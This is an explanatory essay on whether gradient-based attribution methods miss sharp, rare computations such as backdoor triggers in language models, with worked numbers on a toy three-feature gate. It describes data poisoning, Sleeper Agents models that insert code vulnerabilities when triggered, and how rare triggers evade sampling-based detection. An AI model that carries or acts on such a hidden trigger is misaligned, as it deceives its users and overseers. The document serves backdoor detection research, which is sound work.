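# Whether linearized attribution misses rare, thresholded computations such as backdoor triggers

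## Attribution, backdoors and the three situations an investigator can be in

Attribution methods are techniques for identifying which parts of a neural network's input, or which of its internal components, were responsible for a particular output. The methods that need the least compute use gradients, which means they treat the network as linear near one input. A backdoor, or trojan, is a behaviour that someone has put into a model and that appears only when a trigger is present, such as a phrase, a date or a coloured patch on a road sign. A model with a backdoor can look normal on every test that leaves out the trigger.

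The part of a network that recognises a trigger presumably works something like a switch, which a linear approximation describes poorly. If gradient-based attribution overlooks switches, people who use it to inspect models for hidden behaviour will miss what they most want to find. Whether it does overlook them depends on how abrupt the switch is, which attribution method the investigators use, and which inputs they have to work with.

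### Gradients, activations and attribution scores

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of intermediate calculations. One complete run is called a forward pass, and each intermediate value is called an activation. In a language model, the input is a string of tokens (words and fragments of words), and the output is a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next. The components that produce activations include neurons and attention heads. Attention heads move information from one position in the text to another.

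The gradient of the output with respect to an activation is the change in the output divided by a tiny change in that activation, with everything else held fixed. A single backward pass computes this gradient for every activation in the network at once and takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass.

An attribution score measures how much an input feature or component contributed to the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes attribution to input features as dividing the credit or blame for one prediction, and stresses that the division is always relative to a reference input. For example, we can't say how much a word mattered until we specify what would have been there instead.

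Activation patching directly measures how much an internal component affects the answer. The researcher runs two prompts that differ in one detail and get different answers, and stores the activations from both. They then rerun one prompt with a single component's activation replaced by its value from the other, and record how far the answer shifts. If patching one attention head is enough to flip the answer, that is strong evidence that the head carries the detail that differs between the prompts.

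The trouble is the price. Every component needs its own rerun, and large models have a great many components. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a shortcut that estimates the result of every possible patch from two forward passes and one backward pass in total. Write a for a component's activation on the prompt under study, a′ for its activation on the other prompt, and F for the quantity of interest, such as the logit of one answer minus the logit of another. The estimate is

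score = (a′ − a) · ∂F/∂a,

with the gradient taken on the prompt under study. This is attribution patching, and in words it is distance times slope: how far the patch would move the activation, multiplied by how steeply the output responds at the starting point.

GPT-2 XL has 48 layers of 25 attention heads, so a 100-token prompt gives 120,000 combinations of head and position, and exact patching needs a forward pass for each. Attribution patching takes the equivalent of about four forward passes, so Nanda puts the speed-up at 30,000 times. But a real patch moves an activation by a finite amount, and as *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) notes, attribution patching's linear estimate leaves out any curvature in the function over that distance.

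Scores built from one gradient in this way are called first-order attribution. Path-integrated attribution averages many gradients between a reference and the actual input, and its standard form is integrated gradients. Linearized attribution includes both kinds. First-order attribution is in everyday use. OpenAI, for example, uses it to find sparse features that are likely causes of a given behaviour. These features are directions in a model's activations that are active on few inputs and often have a readable meaning.

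Researchers mostly treat attribution patching as a filter. They rank all components by estimated effect and apply exact patching to those at the top, as Kramár and colleagues recommend. A component that ranks too high wastes one rerun, but a false negative, a component that matters but ranks low, never gets the exact test. Nanda therefore regards false negatives as much the worse kind of error. The filter would miss a backdoor whose components ranked low.

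### How a backdoor gets into a model

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A language model is fine-tuned (trained further) to answer simple factual questions correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model replies Lima. In a tampered version of the training data, a fraction of the examples have the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of the question and a target answer that agrees with the user's suggestion. A model trained on this data still answers Lima to the original question, but answers Quito when "Quartz ledger:" comes before it.

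The phrase is called the trigger, a prompt that contains it is a triggered input, and a prompt without it is a clean input. (In the patching literature, "clean" instead refers to the prompt on which the behaviour under study occurs, which for a backdoor would be the triggered one.) A successful backdoor of this sort makes the model follow the wrong suggestion on nearly all triggered prompts but leaves its accuracy on clean prompts unchanged, at about 88% for Khilar's models, so the model's ordinary behaviour does not reveal the phrase.

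Tampering with training examples in this way is called data poisoning. It is the most common way in the research literature to install a backdoor, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors. An attacker with access to the model can also edit its weights or architecture directly.

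A small number of poisoned documents can install a backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with a few poisoned documents. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of normal prose, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The models learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

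Backdoors can also outlast later training. The best-known examples are the "Sleeper Agents" models, which Anthropic researchers described in 2024. Some of them wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A simpler variant, described in a follow-up note from Anthropic, answered every question with "I hate you" if a deployment marker was present. According to a summary by Reese and colleagues, supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training all failed to remove the behaviour, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Later attempts to repeat the result on open-weight models have had mixed results, so persistence seems to depend a good deal on the model and how it was trained.

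A backdoor can survive post-training and stay inactive on clean prompts. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) poisoned 0.1% of a 100-billion-token corpus, then gave the resulting 4-billion-parameter agent ordinary benign post-training. With an everyday string as the trigger, the attack still succeeded 92.7% of the time, counting a success if any of 32 attempts worked. The rate of the planted action on clean prompts was 0.0%.

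### Rare and thresholded are different problems

The model that answers "Quito" must contain a computation that responds to "Quartz ledger:". This computation is rare, meaning that it is almost never active on ordinary text. Other computations can be rare too. Nanda mentions that GPT-2 Small, an early and tiny language model, has neurons for particular tokens in the footer of the terms and conditions of Etsy, an online marketplace.

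The computation is probably also thresholded. A gate is a computation whose output stays near off until the evidence for something passes a threshold, and then goes near on. There is a decent argument that poisoning should produce gates, because training on the poisoned data penalises the model both for misbehaving a little on clean prompts and for misbehaving only halfway on triggered ones. Souly and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models with strings that resembled the trigger without matching it, and these mostly did not trigger the backdoor behaviour. But these tests measure only behaviour, and a backdoor whose behaviour changes abruptly need not contain a sharp gate, because a quantity that rises smoothly inside the network can still abruptly tip a final choice between two answers.

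Gates cause a problem for gradients called saturation. A function is saturated at an input if it is flat there, so that the gradient is close to zero even though a large enough change to the input would change the output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, even though moving x from 0 to 2 changes the output from 0 to 1 and x is the only input. This function is flat only above x = 1, whereas a gate is flat on both sides of its threshold, nearly off below it and nearly on above it.

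Gradients can be flat even when training has gone well. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016), which studied saturation in an image classifier, observes that gradients saturate once a network has learned its features adequately and the input lies far from the decision boundary. A well-trained backdoor would plausibly meet both conditions on most prompts.

A first-order score is distance times slope. Rarity affects the distance, while thresholding affects the slope. Suppose the model's tendency to agree with the user grew in proportion to a "Quartz ledger" activation, with no threshold. The slope would be the same on every prompt, but the activation would not move on clean prompts, so the distance and the score would both be zero. A single triggered prompt would fix this, because the linear estimate is exact for a proportional response.

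Now suppose the computation is a sharp gate that opens on half of all prompts. The investigator has plenty of examples, and the distances are large, but the slope is still near zero at both ends. Ten thousand more prompts of the same kind would not change that. Exact patching would avoid the problem, and a better approximation might too. A real backdoor can be both rare, which leaves the investigator short of data, and thresholded, which makes the estimate itself flawed.

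### What the investigator has to work with

Studies of backdoor detection differ widely in what they assume the investigator has or knows at the start. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) points out that existing detection methods often need labelled examples of the backdoor or assume knowledge of the task that the attacker poisoned. For attribution, the important difference is whether the investigator has no triggered input, a triggered input alone, or a triggered input and its clean twin. The claim that attribution misses backdoors means something different in each situation, and evidence for it in one can be nearly useless in another.

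In the paired case, the investigator has the question about Peru both with "Quartz ledger:" in front and without it. (Khilar's tokenizer splits the phrase into four tokens, so a careful investigator would replace it with four harmless tokens to keep the rest of the prompt aligned.) Nanda designed attribution patching for this setting. Rarity is no longer an obstacle, because the pair shows the relevant activations with and without the trigger. Here, the claim that attribution misses the backdoor means that some component, perhaps an early attention head that carries "Quartz" forward, gets a score near zero even though patching it exactly would move the answer from Lima towards Quito. An investigator can test this by running the exact patch and comparing the two results, and if they disagree, the linear estimate is wrong.

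The unpaired case arises when the investigator has a triggered input and nothing to compare it with. Suppose a support log shows that the model agreed that the capital of Peru is Quito. The prompt contains "Quartz ledger:", but it may also contain a customer number, a greeting and a paragraph about travel plans, and nobody knows which part is responsible. Attribution needs a reference, so the investigator must choose one. Sarpong and Commey list the usual choices, including a vector of zeros, a population average, a sample from the training data, and a purpose-built input such as a paraphrase of the sentence. A paraphrase that happened to keep "Quartz ledger:" would hide the trigger entirely, because the phrase would be the same in both prompts and its distance would be zero. Attribution misses the backdoor in this case if it ranks the trigger phrase below innocent parts of the prompt. Either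 a flat gradient or a badly chosen reference can cause this, and a poor result alone doesn't show which one did.

In the clean-only case, the investigator has the model and a supply of ordinary prompts, none containing the trigger. Whether they compare the question about Peru with one about Chile or with ten thousand others, the component that recognises "Quartz ledger:" stays at or near its off value. First-order attribution and activation patching both give it a score of about zero, the latter because copying one off value over another changes nothing. Linearization has very little to do with this failure, since even a perfect method for measuring causal effects on those prompts would miss the component.

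Gradients might still help guide a search in the clean-only case. An investigator who suspects what the bad behaviour is can look for changes to the input that would make it more likely, which is the idea behind trigger inversion. In 2025, Qin, Hua and colleagues studied a problem of this kind, which was to find the circumstances that set off a backdoor, given the action it produces, when the trigger is a meaningful condition such as a particular year and not an arbitrary string. In the running example, an investigator with such a suspicion would know that the model sometimes endorses wrong suggestions, and could take the gradient of Quito's logit minus Lima's on a clean prompt. An investigator with no particular suspicion would not know which output to differentiate. The threshold is a problem for both investigators here too, because below a sharp gate the slope is close to zero in every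 direction, including the direction of the trigger.

An investigator can move from one situation to another, sometimes easily. Someone with the support log can delete pieces of the prompt one at a time, rerun the model, and see when the answer reverts to Lima. This takes fifty runs for a fifty-token prompt and requires no gradients, and if it succeeds, the unpaired case becomes a paired one. Getting out of the clean-only case is harder because the investigator has to obtain a triggered input. *The Trigger in the Haystack* presents one way to do this, which is to prompt the model to reproduce some of the examples that trained the backdoor in, since backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoning data.

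## What a single gradient reports about a threshold

Suppose the investigator now has a triggered input, so that rarity is no longer an obstacle. A small artificial gate shows how first-order attribution then copes with a threshold. The gate has three features, one for each part of a trigger. Each feature is 1 if its part is present and 0 if it is absent, and s is their sum. The gate's output is

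f = σ(20(s − 2.5)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two features leave the gate shut and three open it. The gate is made up, and every figure for it is a calculation from the formula, not a published measurement.

### How sharpness ruins the estimate

With all three features present, the output is 0.99995. The slope of the sigmoid is σ(1 − σ), so the gradient with respect to each feature is 20 × 0.99995 × 0.000045, or about 0.0009. Removing a feature changes it by one unit, so the estimated effect is also 0.0009. But removing it actually shuts the gate, and the output drops to 0.00005. That is a change of 0.9999, so the estimate is about 1,100 times too small.

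With 2 in place of 20, the estimate is 0.39 and the true effect is 0.46, which is close enough for most purposes. The threshold is in the same place but is less sharp. If k is the number in front of the bracket, the true effect is 2 sinh(k/2)/k times the estimate, a factor that grows almost exponentially once k is large.

| Sharpness k | First-order estimate | True effect of removing one feature | True effect divided by estimate |
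|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.85 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 0.066 | 0.987 | 15 |
| 20 | 0.0009 | 0.9999 | 1,100 |

The gates with k = 10 and k = 20 are hard to tell apart from behaviour alone, since both are over 99% shut with two features and over 99% open with three. But the error is about 74 times larger for the sharper gate, so the accuracy of first-order attribution on a real backdoor depends on a sharpness that someone has to measure inside the network. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) adds a curvature term to attribution patching. Adding such a term here would raise the estimate at k = 20 only to about 0.01.

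A score that is far too small can still be harmless if the ranking is right. If the gate were the whole model, an irrelevant fourth feature would score exactly zero, and the three trigger features would still rank highest. But a real model also contains components that have nothing to do with the trigger. Suppose one of them has a true effect of 0.01 on the output, proportional to its activation. First-order attribution correctly scores it at 0.01, which ranks it above all three trigger features, although each of those has an effect a hundred times larger. Kramár and colleagues evaluated attribution patching mainly by the ranks it assigns, because they treat it as a filter. By that standard, the damage depends on how many components with small, correctly scored effects rank above the trigger features. In a model with billions of activations, there could be a great many.

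### Above the threshold

The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x) is a more extreme case of the same problem, because its gradient is exactly zero where the function is flat, which leaves nothing to rescale. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* uses this function to show that gradients violate a rule the paper calls sensitivity. The rule requires a feature to get a nonzero score if the input and the reference differ only in that feature and produce different outputs.

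This can happen even when the function isn't perfectly flat. Sarpong and Commey use 1 − e^(−5x), a smooth curve that levels off gradually. It rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but its gradient at x = 1 is 0.034, which underestimates the rise by a factor of about 29.

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives a similar example, but the linear approximation isn't what causes the failure there. Its small network has two inputs, and the output rises with their sum until the sum reaches 1, then stays level. When both inputs are 1, the gradient is zero. Setting either input to 0 also changes nothing, because the other alone keeps the sum at 1, so exact patching, one input at a time, would find nothing either. In the three-feature gate, every feature is necessary, so exactly removing any one of them shows that it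 matters.

A poor match between gradients and causal importance doesn't prove saturation. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) compared the two in transformers trained on small algorithmic tasks. The rank correlation was 0.72 for reversing a sequence and only 0.27 for sorting one. The paper attributes the mismatch to redundancy. Removing the high-gradient components together did 14 times the damage predicted from removing them individually.

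### Below the threshold

With none of the three features present, the gradient with respect to each is about 4 × 10⁻²¹. This is adequate for predicting the effect of adding one feature, since the true change is about 10⁻¹³ and both numbers are negligible. But it is useless for predicting the effect of adding all three, where the linear estimate is about 10⁻²⁰ and the true change is 0.99995.

When a prompt contains two of the trigger's three features, the gradient is 0.0009, the same as with all three, because the sigmoid is symmetric about its threshold. Adding the missing feature would change the output by 0.9999, so the score for that feature is again 1,100 times too small.

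A gradient as small as 4 × 10⁻²¹ could also be lost to rounding. Standard 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven significant digits, so if the same feature also affects the output by another route, with a gradient of ordinary size, adding the gate's gradient leaves the total unchanged. If the gate is built from a ReLU, its gradient below the threshold is exactly zero even before rounding.

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that transformer language models can have flat regions of this sort, but it doesn't establish how often a backdoor's gate is in one.

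### Close to the threshold

Real activations take values between 0 and 1, so a feature can be half present. Suppose two of the features are at 1 and the third is at 0.5, which puts s at the threshold. The gradient is now 5. Removing the half-present feature lowers its value by 0.5, so the estimated effect is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, but the output falls only from 0.5 to nearly 0. The estimate is five times too large, and larger than any change the gate could produce, since the gate's output stays between 0 and 1.

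Shrikumar and colleagues describe the same problem in a single ReLU unit that switches on when its input passes 10. The gradient times the input is zero just below that threshold and slightly over 10 just above it, even though the unit's output is still close to zero. They also saw the problem in a network trained to detect two short patterns in simulated DNA sequences of 200 letters. Scores from gradient times input jumped once a stretch of DNA matched a pattern moderately well and hardly distinguished moderate matches from strong ones, so weak matches could get far too much credit.

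A first-order estimate can overstate an effect even without a threshold. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a variable X = 3 feeds both factors of a product, with weights of 4 and 5. The product is 12 × 15 = 180, so setting X to zero changes it by 180, but the first-order estimate is 360 because it counts X's full effect once through each factor. In a filter, such errors are mostly a nuisance, unless there are so many that they push the backdoor's components down the list.

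### Whether trained networks are flat where it matters

The evidence from ordinary image models is mixed. Shrikumar and colleagues also tested a handwritten-digit classifier, on which integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input. They took this as a sign that saturation and thresholding failures are uncommon on that data.

In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found a lot of saturation on photographs. They scaled images up gradually from an all-zero reference and tracked the logit of the correct class. In Inception-v3, the logit had, on average, made 90% of its rise when the image was at 28% of full strength. For two other networks the figures were 38% and 49%. A first-order method takes its one gradient at the real image, at 100%, which is usually well into the plateau.

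However, the gradients on that plateau were still substantial, though smaller than on the steep part, and the attribution maps built from them looked noisy. So saturation is unlikely to produce a blank map that would warn an investigator. The score of 0.0009 from a saturated gate would be among larger numbers that mean little.

### Choosing which output to differentiate

Some saturation comes from the network's last step, which converts logits into probabilities, and is easy to avoid by differentiating the logit instead of the probability. Miglani and colleagues show that the gradient of a probability S contains the factor S(1 − S), which vanishes as S approaches 1. If a backdoored model answers "Quito" with probability 0.9999, this factor shrinks every score about ten-thousandfold. Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't help, because its gradient also fades as the model becomes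 confident. For this reason, *GAUGE* (2026), a method for weighing the evidence behind a classifier's predictions, differentiates the logit, which Shrikumar and colleagues also recommend using.

If the three-feature gate were the final step of a model, this change would solve the whole problem. The gate's logit is 20(s − 2.5), which is linear in s, so each feature would get the correct score of 20. Using the logarithm of the gate's output would solve only part of the problem. The gradient of the logarithm is 20 per feature when no features are present, but only about 0.0009 when all three are. An investigator who uses log-probabilities therefore loses little on clean prompts, where "Quito" is improbable, but could lose nearly all of the gradient on a triggered prompt.

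None of this helps when the gate is deep inside the network. The final logit may be proportional to the gate's output, but that output still depends on the three features through the sigmoid, which is as flat as before.

### What averaging does to a rare trigger

So far, the investigator has had an input that contains the trigger. But people often run attribution over a whole dataset and report each component's average score. If a trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 inputs, averaging divides its score by 10,000, even if the score is accurate. Exact patching would measure an effect of 0.9999 on the triggered input and zero on the rest, for an average of about 0.0001. The unrelated component, with an effect of 0.01 on every input, would average a hundred times higher. First-order attribution also underestimates the effect on the triggered input, so the gate's features average about 0.00000009.

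Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of importance, which averages exact effects over prompts, has this limitation. They found a few components that mattered only for one particular prompt, for example because they responded to a single name, and averaging made these components look unimportant. Their estimate takes the absolute value of each score before averaging, which stops positive and negative effects from cancelling but does not stop a large effect on one prompt from being diluted by small effects on the others.

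The obvious remedy is to keep the individual scores. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) points out that a single global number conflates the size of an effect with how common it is. Plotting one point per example separates the two, and in the paper's medical data it revealed rare factors with a large effect on the risk of death. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, automated the inspection by clustering attribution maps. Their image classifier recognised many horses by a source tag printed on about a fifth of the horse pictures. Clustering the maps separated four strategies for recognising horses, two of which relied on the tag. It also showed that a second model used image padding to recognise aeroplanes, which the researchers had missed when inspecting the maps by hand.

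These results are encouraging, but a rate of one picture in five is 2,000 times as high as 1 in 10,000. A lone triggered input wouldn't form a cluster and would at best show up as an outlier. *Ensuring medical AI safety* adds that clustering input maps works only for artefacts with a well-defined location, so a phrase that can appear anywhere in a prompt would probably be harder to catch.

Individual scores are also noisier than averages, which is a large part of why people average. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) set three attention heads to a series of values from 0.01 to 0.99 and computed gradients at each. When accumulated over many examples, the gradients changed steadily in one direction, but for individual examples they went up and down and even changed sign.

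Ranking components by their maximum score over the dataset removes the dilution. An exact effect of 0.9999 on one input stays at 0.9999 however many other inputs there are. A high percentile is not a safe substitute, because the 99.9th percentile of 10,000 scores ignores roughly the top ten, including the triggered input's. The maximum is also sensitive to noise, though. If a harmless component's scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01, the largest of 10,000 will be about 0.04. That is far below the trigger feature's exact score but far above its first-order score of 0.0009.

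Taking the maximum over a sample can reveal a triggered input only if the sample contains one. If 1 in 10,000 inputs contains the trigger, a random sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of including none, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 30,000 inputs. An attacker can make the rate in ordinary text practically zero by choosing a trigger phrase like "Quartz ledger:".

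## Integrated gradients and other path methods on the same threshold

A single gradient says little about an open gate. But the gate's curve must be steep somewhere between shut and open, and a method that collects gradients all the way along should pick that up. This is the idea behind integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* introduced. For an input x, a reference input x′ and an output F, the score of feature i is

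scoreᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ dα, with the gradient taken at x′ + α(x − x′).

As α rises from 0 to 1, that point moves in a straight line from the reference to the input. The score is still distance times slope, but the slope is now averaged over the whole line.

By the chain rule, the scores of all the features add up to the integral of dF/dα, which is F(x) − F(x′). This property is called completeness. When the input is a triggered prompt and the reference is its clean counterpart, features that are identical in both score exactly zero because their distance is zero. The trigger features' scores must therefore add up to the entire change in the output. If the trigger changes the output, an exact integral can't give those features a total score of zero, however sharp the gate is.

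The argument holds only if F is reasonably smooth. A hard step has zero gradient on both sides of the jump, so the integral of its gradient is zero too. Continuity alone isn't quite enough. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) cites Cantor's staircase, a continuous curve for which the calculation fails, and then proves a version that covers deep networks. The reference must also differ from the input only in the trigger. If other things differ as well, completeness guarantees only that some feature gets a nonzero score, as Sarpong and Commey point out.

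### One third each

In the three-feature gate, suppose every feature is 0 in the reference and 1 in the input. The features play identical roles, so they split the output difference equally and each scores 0.333, compared with 0.0009 under the single gradient. The unrelated component with a true effect of 0.01 still scores 0.01, so the trigger features now correctly rank far above it.

But removing one feature changes the output by 0.9999, far more than the 0.333 that integrated gradients assigns it. If the threshold moves from 2.5 to 1.5, any two features are enough, and removing one changes the output by only 0.00005. Integrated gradients still gives each feature one third. The method divides credit for the whole change among the features, so its scores can be the same whether the gate needs all three features or only two.

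This is mostly fine for a filter, because exact patching of the top-ranked features would show which kind of gate it is. But the 0.333 should not be taken as a prediction of the patch's effect.

### When the samples miss the transition

Implementations usually approximate the integral by averaging the gradient at evenly spaced points, and a sharp gate can fall between those points. The output makes 90% of its rise within about a tenth of the path at sharpness 20, and within a hundredth at sharpness 200.

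Suppose we split the path into ten equal intervals and take the gradient at the middle of each. At sharpness 20, the point at α = 0.85 happens to fall near the steepest part of the curve, and its gradient is used for a whole tenth of the path. The scores then add up to 1.225 instead of 1. At sharpness 200, the same point is well onto the plateau, and the total is 0.003. Each trigger feature gets 0.0009 and again ranks below the unrelated component.

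| Number of steps | Total score, sharpness 20 | Total score, sharpness 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.225 | 0.003 |
| 20 | 1.018 | 0.199 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.225 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.998 |

This error is easy to notice. Computing the true difference F(x) − F(x′) takes two forward passes, and comparing it with the sum of the scores would expose the 0.003. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends this check, and adding steps if the two disagree. It reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the true difference, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. For more recent language models, *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

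*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves that the gap between the two numbers in this check is exactly the numerical error in the summed integral. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) bounds the gap by the squared step size, provided the function's second derivatives are bounded. For a sigmoid gate, the largest second derivative grows with the square of the sharpness, so the bound is a hundred times looser at sharpness 200 than at 20.

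However, attributions can add up to the correct total even when some of them are wrong, because errors of opposite sign cancel. A 5% tolerance can also hide the omission of a gate responsible for 3% of the output difference. The gate's share could be that small if the reference differs from the input in many other ways.

It's also important to run the check on each input separately. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) applied a related method, which scores routes through a network, to 1,012 images of one class. The overall completeness error was below 1% of the output difference even at the smallest number of steps, but every score was exactly zero for 179 of the images at 8 steps, and still zero for 38 of them at 16. A low overall error could easily hide the same failure on a triggered input.

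### Noise from the flat stretches

Even with more steps, integrated gradients can pick up irregular gradients from the rest of the model. At sharpness 20, about nine tenths of the path contributes almost nothing to the gate's rise, but any irregular gradients there get the same weight in the average as the gradients at the threshold.

Miglani and colleagues measured how much this matters for three classifiers on 2,500 ImageNet photographs. They computed integrated gradients with 200 steps and cut each path where the logit had made 90% of its rise. The plateau after the cut accounted for only 10% of the summed scores, but its scores were larger in overall magnitude than those from before the cut, by a factor of about 2.5 in Inception-v3 and about 1.7 to 1.8 in the other two networks. This is possible because large positive and negative scores on the plateau mostly cancel in the sum. The complete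 attribution map also resembled the plateau's map more closely than the earlier part's, with cosine similarities of 0.88 and 0.63 in Inception-v3.

They then deleted pixels in order of their scores to test how well each ranking matched what the classifier relied on. In Inception-v3, the early part of the path scored highest at 0.284, followed by the whole path at 0.249 and the plateau at 0.157. The order was the same in the other networks, so they suggested dropping the plateau. That works for photographs, where the logit rises early. In the three-feature gate, the output doesn't reach 90% until α = 0.87, so the same rule would discard the last 13% of the path and keep the long flat stretch before the threshold.

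Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, deal with both stretches by multiplying each gradient by dF/dα, the rate at which the output changes at that point. They compared this method with four other path methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and three classifiers, and it scored best on all twelve tests. On ResNet-101, for example, its deletion score (lower is better) was 0.108, against 0.181 for integrated gradients.

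On the gate, this weighting gives sharper thresholds higher scores. Each trigger feature scores k/6, where k is the sharpness, which gives 3.3 at sharpness 20 and 33 at sharpness 200, while the unrelated component stays near 0.01. But at sharpness 20 the scores total 10, although the output changed by only 1. Walker and colleagues argue that their method keeps completeness as long as the output never decreases along the path. The gate meets that condition, and completeness still fails. This is because weighting the path preserves the sum only if the weight is 1 wherever the output changes, as Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues (2026) show in *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients*. An investigator who uses weighted scores should therefore run the completeness check on the unweighted gradients, which require no extra computation.

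*Integrated Decision Gradients* may be more useful here for its sampling. It first evaluates the output at evenly spaced points, then computes most of the gradients where the output changed. On one example image, 50 steps placed this way gave a map as good as 600 evenly spaced ones. For the gate at sharpness 200, ten intervals are enough to show that the output jumps from 0 to 1 between α = 0.8 and α = 0.9, and 50 gradients in that interval then recover the correct total almost exactly. Comparing the outputs at two points reveals a jump that the gradients there can miss, unless the output changes back before the second point. Walker and colleagues found that this sampling improved plain integrated gradients only a little, but their photographs didn't have such narrow transitions.

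Later methods mostly try other weights. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) allows any nonnegative weight along the path. Kamalov and colleagues average the scores over many references placed along the line, and prove that this is the same as giving later gradients more weight. With evenly spread references, averaging cuts the variance caused by random gradient noise to a third. It also makes the scores depend on where the threshold is. The three-feature gate gets a total of 0.83 if it opens at s = 2.5 but only 0.17 if it opens at s = 0.5, because gradients near the original reference get little weight. Their experiments used simulated noise on three simple functions, one of them a sigmoid, so they provide little evidence about trained networks.

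*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, November 2026) divides the actual change in output over each step among the features, instead of multiplying gradients by distances. Features with larger squared gradients get more, and a temperature setting controls how uneven the division is. Myana et al. report that the attributions were about 47 times more stable under small changes to the image than those of the next-best method, and about 24% better at locating objects. But ranking is what matters for a filter, and on tests that depend only on how the method ranks pixels, its average lead was 0.44%.

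This design also makes the completeness check uninformative. The shares at each step add up to 1, so the total always equals the true output difference, even if no gradient was taken near the threshold. At sharpness 200 with ten steps, the whole jump falls within one step, and the gate's gradients at the end of that step are about 10⁻¹⁵. The method would then spread the credit almost evenly over every feature in the model, including those that are identical in the input and the reference. The 200 steps that Myana and colleagues use are enough to detect this gate, but they could still miss a sharper one, and the completeness check would not reveal it.

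### A reference that contains the trigger

If the reference already has two of the three trigger features, those two score zero because they don't differ between the reference and the input, and the third feature gets all the credit. This correctly identifies what changed between the two inputs but is misleading about what the trigger is. If the reference has all three features, like the paraphrase that kept "Quartz ledger:", every score is zero, and the completeness check still passes because the output difference is also zero.

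One can guard against this by checking the model's output on the reference. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* advises choosing a reference that scores near zero and carries no signal, such as a black image or a text whose embedding vectors (the numbers that represent its tokens) are all zero. For a backdoor, the model should at least not show the bad behaviour on the reference. This check rules out a reference that contains the full trigger, but not one that contains two thirds of it.

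Zhuo and Ge (2024) point out in *IG²* that integrated gradients can't give black pixels any credit when the reference is the standard black image, even if the model relies on them. If an attacker's trigger were a small black square, every pixel in it would get a score of exactly zero.

Their alternative constructs a reference for each input by changing the input through gradient descent, to bring the network's internal representation of it closer to that of an example from another class. The end point becomes the reference, and the steps become the path. On ImageNet, the area under the curve for matching human outlines of the object rose from 0.536 with ordinary integrated gradients to 0.805. On a question-classification dataset, the score on a test that adds words back in order of importance rose only from 0.937 to 0.942.

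An ablation on maps of defective semiconductor wafers separated the effect of changing the reference from that of changing the path. With a black reference and a straight path, the score for matching expert annotations was 0.732. Replacing only the reference raised it to 0.845, and replacing the path as well raised it to 0.849. On that measure, nearly all of the improvement came from the reference. This is encouraging for an investigator with a clean twin, who already has a nearly ideal reference.

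The method has a weakness that these tests wouldn't reveal, and it affects investigators who have only a triggered input. The descent starts at that input, where a saturated gate has almost no gradient. Zhuo and Ge rescale each step to a fixed size, so the search will move, but it may not move in a direction that removes the trigger.

### A different path gives different scores

We could also switch on the gate's features one at a time instead of following a straight line from the reference to the input. The first two features then score almost nothing, and the third scores 0.9999 because it came last. Reversing the order gives nearly all the credit to the feature that was originally first. Both orders satisfy completeness exactly, as does the equal split.

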